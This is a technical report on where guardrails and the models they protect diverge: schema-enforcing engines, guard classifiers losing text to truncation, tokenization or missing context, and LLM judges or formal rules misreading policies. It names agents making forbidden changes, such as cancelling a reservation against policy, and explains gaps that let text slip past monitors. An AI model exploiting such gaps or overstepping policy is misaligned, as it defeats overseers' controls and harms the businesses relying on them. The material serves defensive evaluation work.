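One document per schema can't show everything an engine would permit, so Geng and colleagues also used the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which has examples of valid and invalid documents for each feature of the language. They fed these examples to the four open-source engines token by token to see whether each engine would have let a model write them. The table shows the results for 1,976 medium-sized schemas from GitHub and the number of test-suite categories, out of 43, in which each kind of failure occurred at least once.

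| Engine | Schemas accepted | Schemas with valid output | Compliance rate | Categories with compile errors | Over-constrained categories | Under-constrained categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 87% | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| Llamacpp | 77% | 57% | 74% | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 66% | 3 | 5 | 38 |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 40% | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 92% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
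| No engine | 100% | 38% | 38% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

XGrammar and Guidance accepted the same share of the GitHub schemas, but their failures on the test suite differed. XGrammar compiled almost everything but then permitted invalid documents in 38 categories, while Guidance permitted an invalid document in only one category but refused to compile something in 25. OpenAI's engine accepted few schemas but usually enforced the ones it accepted. Outlines' low compliance rate comes mainly from timeouts, so it is weak evidence of whether Outlines misreads schemas.

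If an engine doesn't enforce a limit that the model's output normally stays within, ordinary tests will still pass. On the simplest set, schemas for function calls, the model produced valid output 90 percent of the time without an engine and 93 percent with XGrammar. The missing limit matters when the model makes an unusual mistake or follows an injected instruction.

The category counts don't measure how often users meet a problem, since one failing example is enough to mark a category and some features are rare in practice. The tested versions of the engines date from late 2024, so the ranking is a poor guide to current versions, though the definitions and test method should stay useful for longer. The benchmark also comes from the project that develops Guidance, the engine with the best overall results.

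Another limit, according to *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), is that JSONSchemaBench measures schema support and speed but not whether the values in the output are accurate. A payment of 60 euros to the wrong supplier can still satisfy its schema.

### Rejecting a rule or ignoring it

A program given a rule it doesn't support can refuse to start, or it can run without the rule. Refusing exposes the gap immediately but can make a product hard to use. If OpenAI's engine rejects a schema, the developer has to rewrite it and may simply delete the keyword that caused the error. The constraint is then lost, as it would have been with an engine that ignores unsupported keywords, but the developer knows it is missing.

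Compatibility is the best argument for ignoring unknown rules. A team may share one settings file while its members run different versions of a program. If an unfamiliar key stopped the program, a colleague who added a new option would stop it for everyone who hadn't updated.

That argument is much stronger for a colour theme than for a deny rule. Ignoring an allow rule gives the user an extra prompt, whereas ignoring a deny rule removes a protection. Anthropic sometimes makes a similar distinction. If an organisation's managed settings contain an invalid entry, Claude Code enforces the rest and gives certain keys a stricter value until someone corrects the mistake. For a user's own files, it displays an error when an interactive session starts. An unattended run skips the broken file or entry and continues without displaying this error, so a stray comma can go unnoticed and disable every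 deny rule in a personal settings file.

The sandbox also has a permissive default. If it can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has turned on `failIfUnavailable`. This default lets people keep working on machines that don't support the sandbox, but it is wrong for organisations that depend on the sandbox as a security control, and Anthropic tells them to change it.

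A structured-output engine can ignore a keyword that it can't enforce during generation, provided that it tells the developer and a full validator checks the finished document before any tool acts on it. An amount of 600 then causes an error and a second attempt instead of a payment. The validator also needs the right options. If format checks are off, which is the default in the Python library that Geng and colleagues used, it will accept an email field that contains no email address.

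## Text classifiers and the models they protect

Many guardrails screen text, such as a user's message, an attached document or a chatbot's answer. The checker is usually a guard model that scores the text, and the guardrail blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. The executor is the protected model. No grammar determines what a paragraph means the way Bash's grammar determines what a command does, so the two models will sometimes interpret the same text differently whatever their makers do. Engineers could prevent other disagreements, which can arise when ordinary software converts, splits or discards text before either model receives it.

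### From characters to a verdict

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a long letter from a supplier. The application extracts the characters from the file and may normalize them, converting equivalent characters to one form. The guard model's tokenizer then splits the result into tokens. If the tokens exceed the guard model's context window, the software either cuts off the excess (truncation) or divides the text into segments. The guard model then scores what it receives.

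The application sends the letter to the protected model separately, combined with the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation and the user's request. The protected model may also split this prompt with a different tokenizer from the classifier's. The classifier and the protected model can receive different material at four points.

| Stage | Guard model may receive | Protected model may receive |
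|---|---|---|
| Characters | Normalized text | The original characters |
| Tokens | Units from the guard's tokenizer | Units from its own tokenizer |
| Length | The beginning, or separate segments | The whole text |
| Context | One message or one answer | The instructions, conversation and attachments |

For a text x and its surrounding conversation c, the two inputs are

guard model: cut(tok_G(norm(x)))

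protected model: tok_M(c, x)

where tok_G and tok_M are the two tokenizers.

In an ordinary classification error, by contrast, the guard model receives the entire letter, with the context it needs, and still gives it the wrong score. To distinguish this from a mismatch, one can restore the missing or altered material and score the text again. If the guard model blocks the letter once it receives page four, truncation caused the miss. If it already had page four, the remedy is better training or a different threshold.

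Tokenization is a borderline case, because the guard model and the model it protects start from the same characters, and the guard model may have all the information it needs. It makes sense to call it a mismatch when splitting the same characters differently would change the guard model's verdict.

### What Unicode normalization repairs and destroys

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, often provides several ways to encode the same text. For example, "Ç" can be a single character or a "C" followed by a separate cedilla. The two versions look identical on screen, but a filter that compares characters treats them as different, and a tokenizer may split them differently.

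The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences should always look and behave the same, like the two versions of "Ç". Compatibility-equivalent sequences represent the same underlying characters but may look different, like "¼" and "1/4". The standard has four normalization forms, two for each kind.

| Form | Equivalence it applies | "Ç" becomes | "2⁵" becomes |
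|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | Canonical | One character | 2⁵ |
| NFD | Canonical | Two characters | 2⁵ |
| NFKC | Compatibility | One character | 25 |
| NFKD | Compatibility | Two characters | 25 |

The compatibility forms are useful for matching text, but they can change its meaning. For example, both turn 2⁵ into 25. The standard warns against applying them blindly to arbitrary text. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* FAQ recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, especially where security is a concern.

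None of the four forms merges look-alike letters from different alphabets, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", so some developers add further steps. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that also replaces look-alike letters with Latin ones, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces. This does little harm in English, but in French *pêche* (fishing) and *péché* (sin) both become "peche", and Persian spelling needs one of the deleted invisible characters.

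An application that assembles a prompt from several pieces has to normalize the finished prompt, even if it has already normalized each piece. Joining two normalized strings can produce one that isn't normalized, because an accent at the start of the second can combine with the last letter of the first. Repeating the conversion does no harm. Normalization can also lengthen text, with one character expanding to as many as 18 under the compatibility forms, so a length check belongs after it.

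If only the guard model receives the normalized letter, the protected model acts on characters that the guard model never scored. Sending the normalized copy to both models removes that difference, but the protected model may then summarise a letter in which 2⁵ has become 25. NFC is usually safe to apply for both models. More aggressive conversions are better suited to a copy that only the guard model receives, if the operator accepts that the two models will read different text.

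### Normalizing the training data

Developers can normalize the texts a guard model is trained on, the texts it later screens, or both. Evidence on which works best comes from a related task, telling AI-written text from human writing. Mady and colleagues trained versions of one detector on normalized and unnormalized data, and ran each with and without normalization at inference, when the detector scores new text. They tested every combination on 672,000 texts whose labels they never saw. The table gives the share of AI-written texts that each combination detected when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the human-written ones.

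| Training data | Text at inference | AI-written texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Normalized | 96.57% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52% |
| Original | Original | 93.78% |
| Normalized | Original | 79.48% |

Normalizing text at inference helped the detector regardless of its training data. Normalizing the training data hurt, because the original collection contained many texts in several versions that differed only at the character level. Normalization made these versions identical, and routine deduplication then removed the extra copies, leaving the detector far fewer altered texts to learn from. In a sample of 1,892 rows, only 1,223 distinct texts remained, a loss of 35.4 percent.

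The detector trained on normalized text and then used to score original text did worst. Its 14-point deficit is large enough to take seriously, but the gap of about two points between the top two rows is not, because each figure comes from a single training run, and three runs of one configuration with different random starting points differed by more than ten points. A second set of detectors with an extra component showed the same pattern, with gaps of 18 and 7 points.

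Almost all the benefit came from two of the benchmark's twelve categories of text, both with character changes that normalization reverses. On three other collections without such changes, the four combinations differed by less than half a percentage point on average. The study covers only English, and the training result applies to guard models only if their training data also contains altered copies that normalization would merge. Still, the detector uses DeBERTa, a family of small language models from Microsoft that Meta also uses for its guard model, so Meta's model might well behave similarly.

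### Prompt Guard 2

Meta publishes Prompt Guard, a small classifier that labels text as benign or malicious. It looks for prompt injections and for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to override a model's safety training. Hugging Face (2025) announced version 2 on 29 April 2025.

Prompt Guard has to process text quickly, so it is much smaller than the models it protects. Its tokenizer also differs from theirs because Meta built it on DeBERTa, not Llama. A common word that is usually a single token may become several fragments if copying it from a PDF adds a stray space. A large language model can often still recognize the word, but a small classifier's training data may have contained too few examples of those fragments for it to do the same. Mady and colleagues compared DeBERTa with two other families of classifier and found that the tokenizers of all three break words with substituted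 characters into fragments, so choosing a different family would not be enough to fix the problem.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* reports a modified tokenizer that resists fragmented tokens and inserted whitespace. The card compares version 1 with the 86-million-parameter and 22-million-parameter models of version 2.

| Model | Attacks detected at 1% false alarms | AUC, English | AUC, multilingual | Attacks prevented in AgentDojo | Time per text |
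|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 21.2% | 0.987 | 0.983 | 67.6% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 97.5% | 0.998 | 0.995 | 81.2% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 88.7% | 0.995 | 0.942 | 78.4% | 19.3 ms |

The first column of figures is for English. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks for agents. Its figures are for a guard model that is allowed to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3 percent.

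Version 1 had an AUC of 0.987 because it usually gave attacks higher scores than harmless texts. But enough harmless texts scored highly that a threshold strict enough to limit false alarms to 1 percent caught only 21.2 percent of attacks. Version 2 caught 97.5 percent under the same limit. Meta attributes the improvement to a new loss function, the formula that measures a model's errors during training. It includes a penalty that discourages the model from overfitting to the harmless examples it trains on, which makes it more precise on unfamiliar kinds of text.

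Version 2 was also trained on a larger dataset, which included attacks on earlier versions of Prompt Guard. Meta's *PromptGuard 2* describes a narrower task, limited to explicit jailbreaking techniques. Meta dropped version 1's separate label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally because it found that category too broad to be useful. Since Meta made all these changes together, the table doesn't show how much the tokenizer contributed. To find out, Meta would have to train two versions that differ only in their tokenizers and test them on text with altered spacing.

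Another remedy is to give the guard model the same tokenizer as the protected model. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4, a larger guard model that shares its tokenizer and image-processing component with only two Llama 4 models, though Meta also supports using it with the Llama 3 family. Developers should also give the guard images at the same resolution and aspect ratio as those the protected model receives.

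### A document longer than the window

Prompt Guard 2 can process 512 tokens at a time. If the supplier's letter is 2,000 tokens long and the software cuts it off at the limit, the guard model inspects

512 / 2,000 = 25.6%

of the letter, or about 26 percent. The protected model still receives all of it. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* advises developers to split longer text into segments and scan them in parallel. Four segments cover the whole letter, leaving aside the few positions that the classifier reserves for its own markers.

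But each segment is another chance of a false alarm. If the application flags the letter whenever it flags any segment, and each harmless segment has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm independently of the others, the rate for the letter is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁴ ≈ 3.9%

If errors were independent across segments, a harmless report of 50 segments would be flagged about 40 percent of the time. Segments of one document tend to resemble each other, so their errors probably aren't independent, and the true false-alarm rate for the four-segment letter should lie between 1 and 3.9 percent. With independent errors, an operator who wants to keep that rate at 1 percent has to set the threshold so that only 0.25 percent of harmless segments exceed it. The guard model will then miss more attacks than in Meta's figures, because those figures allow a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per text.

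A sentence can also lose its meaning when it is split between two segments. Overlapping the segments solves this. F5's *Prompt Guard*, the documentation for an experimental product built on Meta's model, describes segments that by default share half their length with the next one. With segments of 512 tokens, any passage of up to 256 tokens falls entirely within at least one segment. The letter needs seven overlapping segments instead of four, which takes more computing and raises the risk of false alarms.

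Overlap doesn't help when the meaning of a passage depends on text much further away. A security training handout might begin by telling staff not to act on the emails on the following pages, because they are examples of fraud. A guard model that receives only page five can't tell that the email on it is an example, and may block the handout. It may also let through a harmful instruction on page five that seems harmless without a definition on page one.

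An application that counts tokens with the protected model's tokenizer may also create segments that are too long for the guard model, whose own tokenizer can split the same text into more tokens. If the guard's software truncates these segments without warning, the end of each one goes unchecked.

Google's Model Armor, a cloud service that screens prompts and answers, used to give no warning when text was too long for its prompt-injection filter. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* listed the filter's limit as 2,000 tokens and noted that detection became less accurate on longer text, "but no error is returned". On 28 July 2025, Google raised the limit to 10,000 tokens and the service began to return a separate result when it found nothing in text over the limit, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2025).

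The limit is now 65,536 tokens, and Google Cloud documents three main results: a match, no match, and "execution skipped". The third is a clear improvement, but its effect depends on the application. If a program blocks text only when the service reports a match, the guardrail fails open and lets skipped text through.

An "execution skipped" result can conceal a match. Operators can write exclusion rules, which exempt some matches from a filter, but the service applies these rules to only about the first 130,000 tokens. If a longer text contains a match and no exclusion rule covers it in that first part, the service returns "execution skipped" because it can't confirm whether a rule would have applied to the rest. Applications should treat this result as inconclusive and split the text, refuse it or refer it to a person.

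### Answers without their questions

Suppose a chatbot answers, "Yes, two tablets every six hours is fine." This may be sensible advice for an adult with a headache and dangerous advice for a toddler. The specification permits the answer when the question is about the adult and forbids it when the question is about the toddler. A classifier that receives only the answer has to give it the same score in both cases, so it must misjudge one of them, however much it is trained.

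Meta's instructions for Llama Guard 4 require developers to include the user's message when checking an answer, because it provides important context, and to leave out the answer when checking the user's message. Other guards omit more of the conversation. By default, F5's product skips the operator's instructions and the assistant's earlier messages when it looks for prompt injection. This saves time and may avoid false alarms, but the protected model still receives everything the guard skipped.

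Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also worked with partial context at first. These are guard models that Anthropic trains on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what its Claude models may discuss. In the 2025 version, one classifier examined the user's prompt and another examined only the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but later tests showed that it could miss harm that was apparent only from the prompt and answer together.

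*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement called an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the protected model generates it, reading each batch alongside the prompt and the answer so far. It needed no special training because Anthropic's existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

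Anthropic tested the systems by inviting people to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a method that worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. The table also includes two later Anthropic systems that use less compute. Compute figures are relative to the separate classifiers.

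| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

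The exchange classifier cut the rate of vulnerabilities by more than half, but two events are very few. If both systems had the same underlying rate and every query were an independent trial, the exchange classifier would do this well by chance about a quarter of the time. Together, the three systems that receive whole exchanges had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. That result is harder to attribute to chance, but Anthropic changed the questions and the testers' payment scheme during the testing.

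The two systems differed in model size as well as context. The old answer classifier was a smaller model than the exchange classifier, which is why the new system needed 50 percent more compute, so some of the improvement may come from using a larger model to check answers. The systems also protected different Claude models, a difference that Cunningham and colleagues consider minor. These differences make the figures weaker evidence of how much it helps to give a classifier the question. The argument for doing so doesn't depend on the figures, since no classifier can use information that it never receives.

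### Making whole-exchange checks affordable

To reduce the computation required, Anthropic put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. It screens every exchange and passes about 10 percent of the traffic to the larger classifier. Because it escalates suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them, its false alarms use some computing time but don't inconvenience users. The larger classifier never examines anything the smaller one misses.

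The final system replaces this first stage with a linear probe, which applies a simple formula to the protected model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes each token). The probe escalates about 5.5 percent of traffic to an exchange classifier. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average, 55 percent from the probe and 45 percent from the classifier. Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87 percent relative to the 0.38 percent refusal rate of the system it described in 2025. Compared with the 0.073 percent in the table, they fell by about a third.

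A probe also avoids several of the mismatches described above because its input comes from the protected model's own processing. It works with the same tokens and conversation, without a second tokenizer or a shorter window, but it can still misclassify them. The exchange classifier in the second stage is a separate model.

Even a probe has only partial context in one respect, because it has to judge an answer before the answer is complete. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one becomes harmful. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 percent estimate of harm throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the error at each token t by

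w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σₛ exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the probe's raw score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, the sum runs over all the positions that the probe scores, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. Positions that the probe considers harmless receive little weight, so it can rate the shared paragraph as harmless at almost no penalty. A confident false alarm receives a lot of weight, which is appropriate because a single flag stops the rest of the answer.

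Using a probe requires access to a model's activations, which developers who rent a model through an online service usually don't have. They need a separate guard model, and should at least compare how its tokenizer and the rented model's tokenizer split typical text.

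## Written policies interpreted by language models

Many companies write their rules in prose, such as a staff handbook or customer service instructions. To apply such a policy to an AI agent, an operator can have a language model judge each proposed action against the text. Alternatively, a model can translate the text into executable rules once, and ordinary code can check every action against them. Either way, a language model interprets the text, and its interpretation may differ from what the policy's author meant.

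### One refund rule, two routes

Suppose a shop's policy contains the sentence "Refunds over 100 dollars need approval". On the judging route, the checker sends the policy text T, the proposed refund s and the relevant records σ to a judge model J, which answers each time:

C(s, σ) = J(T, s, σ)

On the translation route, a model M converts the text into a formal rule F before the agent starts work, and code then applies F to every refund:

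F = M(T), then C(s, σ) = F(s, σ)

Here F might be "if the amount is over 100, there must be an approval". An ordinary week in the shop would produce cases that this rule doesn't settle, even though it looks precise.

| Case | Reading that lets it through | Reading that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A refund of 95 euros, when a euro is worth 1.10 dollars | 95 is less than 100 | The refund is worth 104.50 dollars |
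| Two refunds of 60 dollars on one order | Each is under the limit | Together they come to 120 dollars |
| A refund of 150 dollars, where the customer writes that a manager has agreed | Someone has approved it | The shop has no record of an approval |

A judge settles such questions case by case, so it can take account of circumstances the author never thought of, but it may also treat two identical refunds differently. A translator settles them once, so the code repeats any mistake on every similar refund, but the shop's staff can read F beforehand and correct it.

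### Judges that read the same policy differently

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three judge models the whole document, a user's request and an OpenAI model's response, and had each judge assess whether the response complied. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and OpenAI's o3 35.5 percent. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 percent of the responses.

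Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Kappa statistics correct for this with the formula

κ = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_a is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judges kept their overall rates but assigned verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa is for two judges, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The three judges agreed on 72.3 percent of responses on average and flagged 40 percent. Random verdicts at that rate would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 percent of the time, so kappa is (0.723 − 0.52) / 0.48, or 0.42.

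Which judge was stricter varied by case. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the response violated the requirement to be factual, while o3 found no false statement in it. When another user asked how a bank assesses loans, o3 was stricter, faulting the answer for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. An operator therefore can't make the judges agree by adjusting one judge's threshold.

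The method of combining verdicts mattered even more. Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against the spec. Among requests where those models' responses differed most, all five counted as breaking the spec on 9.7 percent when two of three judges had to flag each response, and on 49.4 percent when one judge was enough.

Zhang and colleagues made these requests hard on purpose by having models write them so that two reasonable values conflicted. The judges would probably agree more often on requests about refunds. Zhang and colleagues also argue that disagreement helps a policy's author by showing which passages need a definition or an example. That seems right, provided someone checks that the judges understood the case, as Zhang and colleagues did. They attribute most of the disagreements to differing interpretations rather than to judges overlooking something.

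*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured "three-way consistency" between a company's published rules, its model's responses and the verdicts of its own model as judge, which might be expected to interpret the company's rules best. The study used 46 statements from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 that Google had published for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow, with 20 prompts for each statement. Anthropic's judge rated its own model's responses compliant 81.6 percent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 percent and Google's 64 percent.

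A low score can mean that the model broke the rule or that the judge misread it, and a high score can mean that both misread it in the same way. Ahmed and colleagues found that averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies changed the results little, so judges probably don't favour their own company's model by much. The scores don't measure everyday compliance, since Ahmed and colleagues selected prompts that would draw out a range of good and bad responses.

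Under one OpenAI statement, models should try to prevent imminent harm, but also add a disclaimer and give only generic advice. The judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues criticize the judges for following the statement's narrow wording over its spirit, and also criticize the statement as badly worded. The criticism of the wording seems stronger, because the judges applied the sentence as written, and a translator would probably have produced a rule with the same defect.

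### Reliable verdicts that are wrong

If two judges both ignore exchange rates, they will agree about every refund in euros, and kappa will be 1. Checking whether they are right requires a standard that doesn't depend on them. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) built one for tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. Two OpenAI models worked as agents on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks, each in four configurations with three repetitions, for a total of 2,160 episodes.

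Im scored every episode in four ways. The benchmark's native scoring compared the final database and required actions with a stored correct answer. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the transcript twice, first without the policy and then with it. The fourth method, the boundary evaluator, used no model. It compared whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one.

When the judge without the policy evaluated the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time. But it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2 percent of episodes, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed. In a typical case, an agent cancelled a flight reservation although the policy required it to refuse, and the judge passed the episode after the conversation ended politely.

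Native scoring can be wrong too, so two people labelled 120 of the episodes without knowing any evaluator's verdict. They confirmed 53 episodes in which the agent had made some wrong decision about changing data, including 11 in which it had made a forbidden change, and 55 that were correct in every respect. The table compares the evaluators on these confirmed episodes, with the judges reading complete transcripts.

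| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, no policy | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 24 | 2 |
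| Native scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

Giving the policy to the two weaker judges made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, caught nearly every violation once it had the policy, but it also marked 40 of the 55 correct episodes as violations. Some of those 40 may be episodes in which the agent made a mistake and then corrected it. The annotators counted such episodes as compliant if they ended in a permitted state, but the judge may have penalised the mistake.

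The boundary evaluator caught all 11 forbidden changes, but this was almost guaranteed because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task expected none, which is the condition the evaluator checks. The middle column is a fairer comparison. The evaluator caught 24 of the 53 cases there, because it doesn't check whether an expected change had the right content. It also depends on someone having recorded in advance which requests call for a change. A shop could do that for refunds, and the check would then take almost no resources to run.

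Policy compliance was the hardest to judge. On estimates weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes, the four evaluators matched the human labels 59.5 to 67.2 percent of the time, while answering "compliant" every time would have scored 68.8 percent. The two annotators agreed with each other on 65.0 percent of episodes at first and on 74.2 percent after a meeting to clarify the criterion. Cohen's kappa nevertheless fell from 0.317 to 0.306, because both had become more inclined to answer "compliant", which raised the expected chance agreement from about 49 to 63 percent. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this kind of imbalance, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. Reporting only one of the two statistics would have misrepresented the meeting's effect.

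The human standard also has weaknesses. The two annotators were Im and a colleague, and 11 forbidden changes are too few to rank the judges precisely.

### When the judge controls the action

A judge that reviews finished conversations can report a bad refund only after the agent has issued it. Im also tested a gate, in which GPT-4.1-mini checked each proposed database change against the policy before the change took effect. In the strictest configuration, the agent could revise a rejected change twice. If the gate still rejected it, the gate blocked the change and ended the episode.

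Without a gate, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3 percent of airline episodes and 0.8 percent of retail episodes. The strictest gate did not reduce these rates by a statistically significant amount. With one of the agents, it seemed to make retail results worse, turning 17 successes into failures and 4 failures into successes, but this difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

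Im traced two of the retail failures to the evidence given to the gate, which included the whole policy but only a digest of the conversation, made from the first 800 characters of each of the latest 20 messages. In one episode, a tool's output showed that an order was still pending, but only at character 950, so the digest omitted it. The gate rejected a legitimate change to the order five times, mostly because it found no confirmation of the order's status. In the other, the digest had shrunk to eight messages and no longer included the customer's authentication. Both are input mismatches, like a classifier's truncated window, and a clearer policy wouldn't have helped. Two episodes can't show how much of the overall result the digest explains.

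### Translating the policy into logic

Amazon's cloud division sells a translation service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, it extracts if-then rules and variables from a source document. The refund rule could become

(=> (> refundAmount 100) requiresApproval)

where the arrow means "implies". Each variable has a description in plain language, and AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation. In its example, a user mentions two years of service, and a good description of `tenureMonths` tells the system to convert this to 24 months. For the shop, the description of `refundAmount` is the place to state that the amount is in dollars and includes earlier refunds on the same order.

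Although AWS translates the policy ahead of time, every check still uses language models because the questions and answers are also prose. Suppose a customer asks about a 150-dollar refund and the chatbot answers that it needs no approval. Models first translate the exchange into `refundAmount = 150` and `requiresApproval = false`. A solver, a program that tests logical statements for consistency, then finds that the answer contradicts the rule. AWS describes the solver's check as mathematically sound but warns that the translation may contain errors.

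To catch those errors, several models translate each exchange independently. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations are logically equivalent, and the operator sets a minimum. If the score is lower, the service returns "translation ambiguous" with up to two competing readings. Comparing translations is a sensible way to detect unclear language, but the models all use the same variable descriptions. If the description of `refundAmount` doesn't mention currency, they may all translate 95 euros as 95, which would result in a full confidence score.

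A "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who plans to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may find the plan valid. It should list the fake note among the parts it couldn't translate, which AWS advises treating as a warning. An application that checks only for a "valid" result will miss that warning.

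AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* recommends testing the rules with generated scenarios and testing the translation with sample questions and answers. The service also produces a fidelity report, which links each rule to the statements in the source document that support it and scores the policy for coverage and accuracy. A manager who can't read formal logic can use the report to look for a missing exception.

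### What a proof about the formal rule leaves open

Tool calls are already structured, so a gate can check them without translating each request. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that compiles a written policy into rules and enforces them on an agent's calls. To measure violations on tau2-bench, its developers wrote separate reference rules by hand, 16 for the airline domain and 11 for retail, and replayed the recorded calls against them. If they had used the compiled rules instead, both the gate and the measurement would have missed violations of any clause that was compiled incorrectly. Hand-written rules can also have gaps, and the developers added two of the retail rules only after an audit.

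A formal gate needs two properties before it satisfies the agreement condition. Let P be the effects that the author's policy permits and P_F those that the formal rule permits:

proof: C(s, σ) = allow ⇒ E(s, σ) ⊆ P_F

fidelity: P_F ⊆ P

A theorem prover can prove that the gate enforces the formal policy F, but F may not match what the policy's author meant. Suppose F applies the 100-dollar limit to each refund separately, while the author meant it to apply to the total for an order. The gate may then provably enforce F and still let through two unapproved 60-dollar refunds on the same order.

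A formal rule that is stricter than the written policy blocks calls that the policy allows. In *LEANGUARD*, two of the 45 formal rules are stricter than the written policies, and the evaluation separately counts the calls they block. The 45 rules cover only the parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. In tests on a second benchmark, the system also requires permission for an action to come from a trusted part of the application, and sensitive changes need a fresh confirmation that works only once. A customer's email reporting what a manager said would not count as permission.

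Researchers have begun to measure fidelity separately. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) scores a generated specification for formal validity, equivalence to a reference and behaviour on examples, since a specification can be well formed and still mean the wrong thing. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, which exposes ambiguity by producing several formal versions of one requirement and testing whether they are equivalent. It also translates a formal version back into prose and formalises that prose again to check whether the meaning has changed. If one version of the refund rule adds up the refunds on an order and another doesn't, the rule's author has to choose between them, because P is undefined for split refunds until then and no fidelity test can settle them.

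Reviewers might also want to know whether a translated rule can ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can decide this for every policy if the policy language allows two counters that can go up and down and rules that test whether a counter is zero. An algorithm can always decide this for a narrower class of policies, which includes spending caps and revoked access, so a policy language limited to that class is easier to audit.

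### Guarantees that depend on a fallible answer

Many formal rules contain a condition that only a model can evaluate. The shop's gate might add up refunds exactly but use a model to judge whether the conversation contains a genuine approval. Ray's theorem about what a gate can enforce takes the model's output as given. If the model wrongly classifies a customer's claim of a manager's approval as genuine, the gate allows the refund. The theorem still holds, because the gate correctly applied the rule to the model's wrong output.

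Ray tested a similar judgement about authority, using 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair contained the same action and instruction, but in one the instruction came from the user and in the other it came from a tool's output, which has no authority to give orders. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised case as more suspicious in 96.7 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 56.1 percent, and a half-billion-parameter model scored 50 percent, which is chance. A model can sometimes answer a narrow question like this well, but an operator has to test the particular model.

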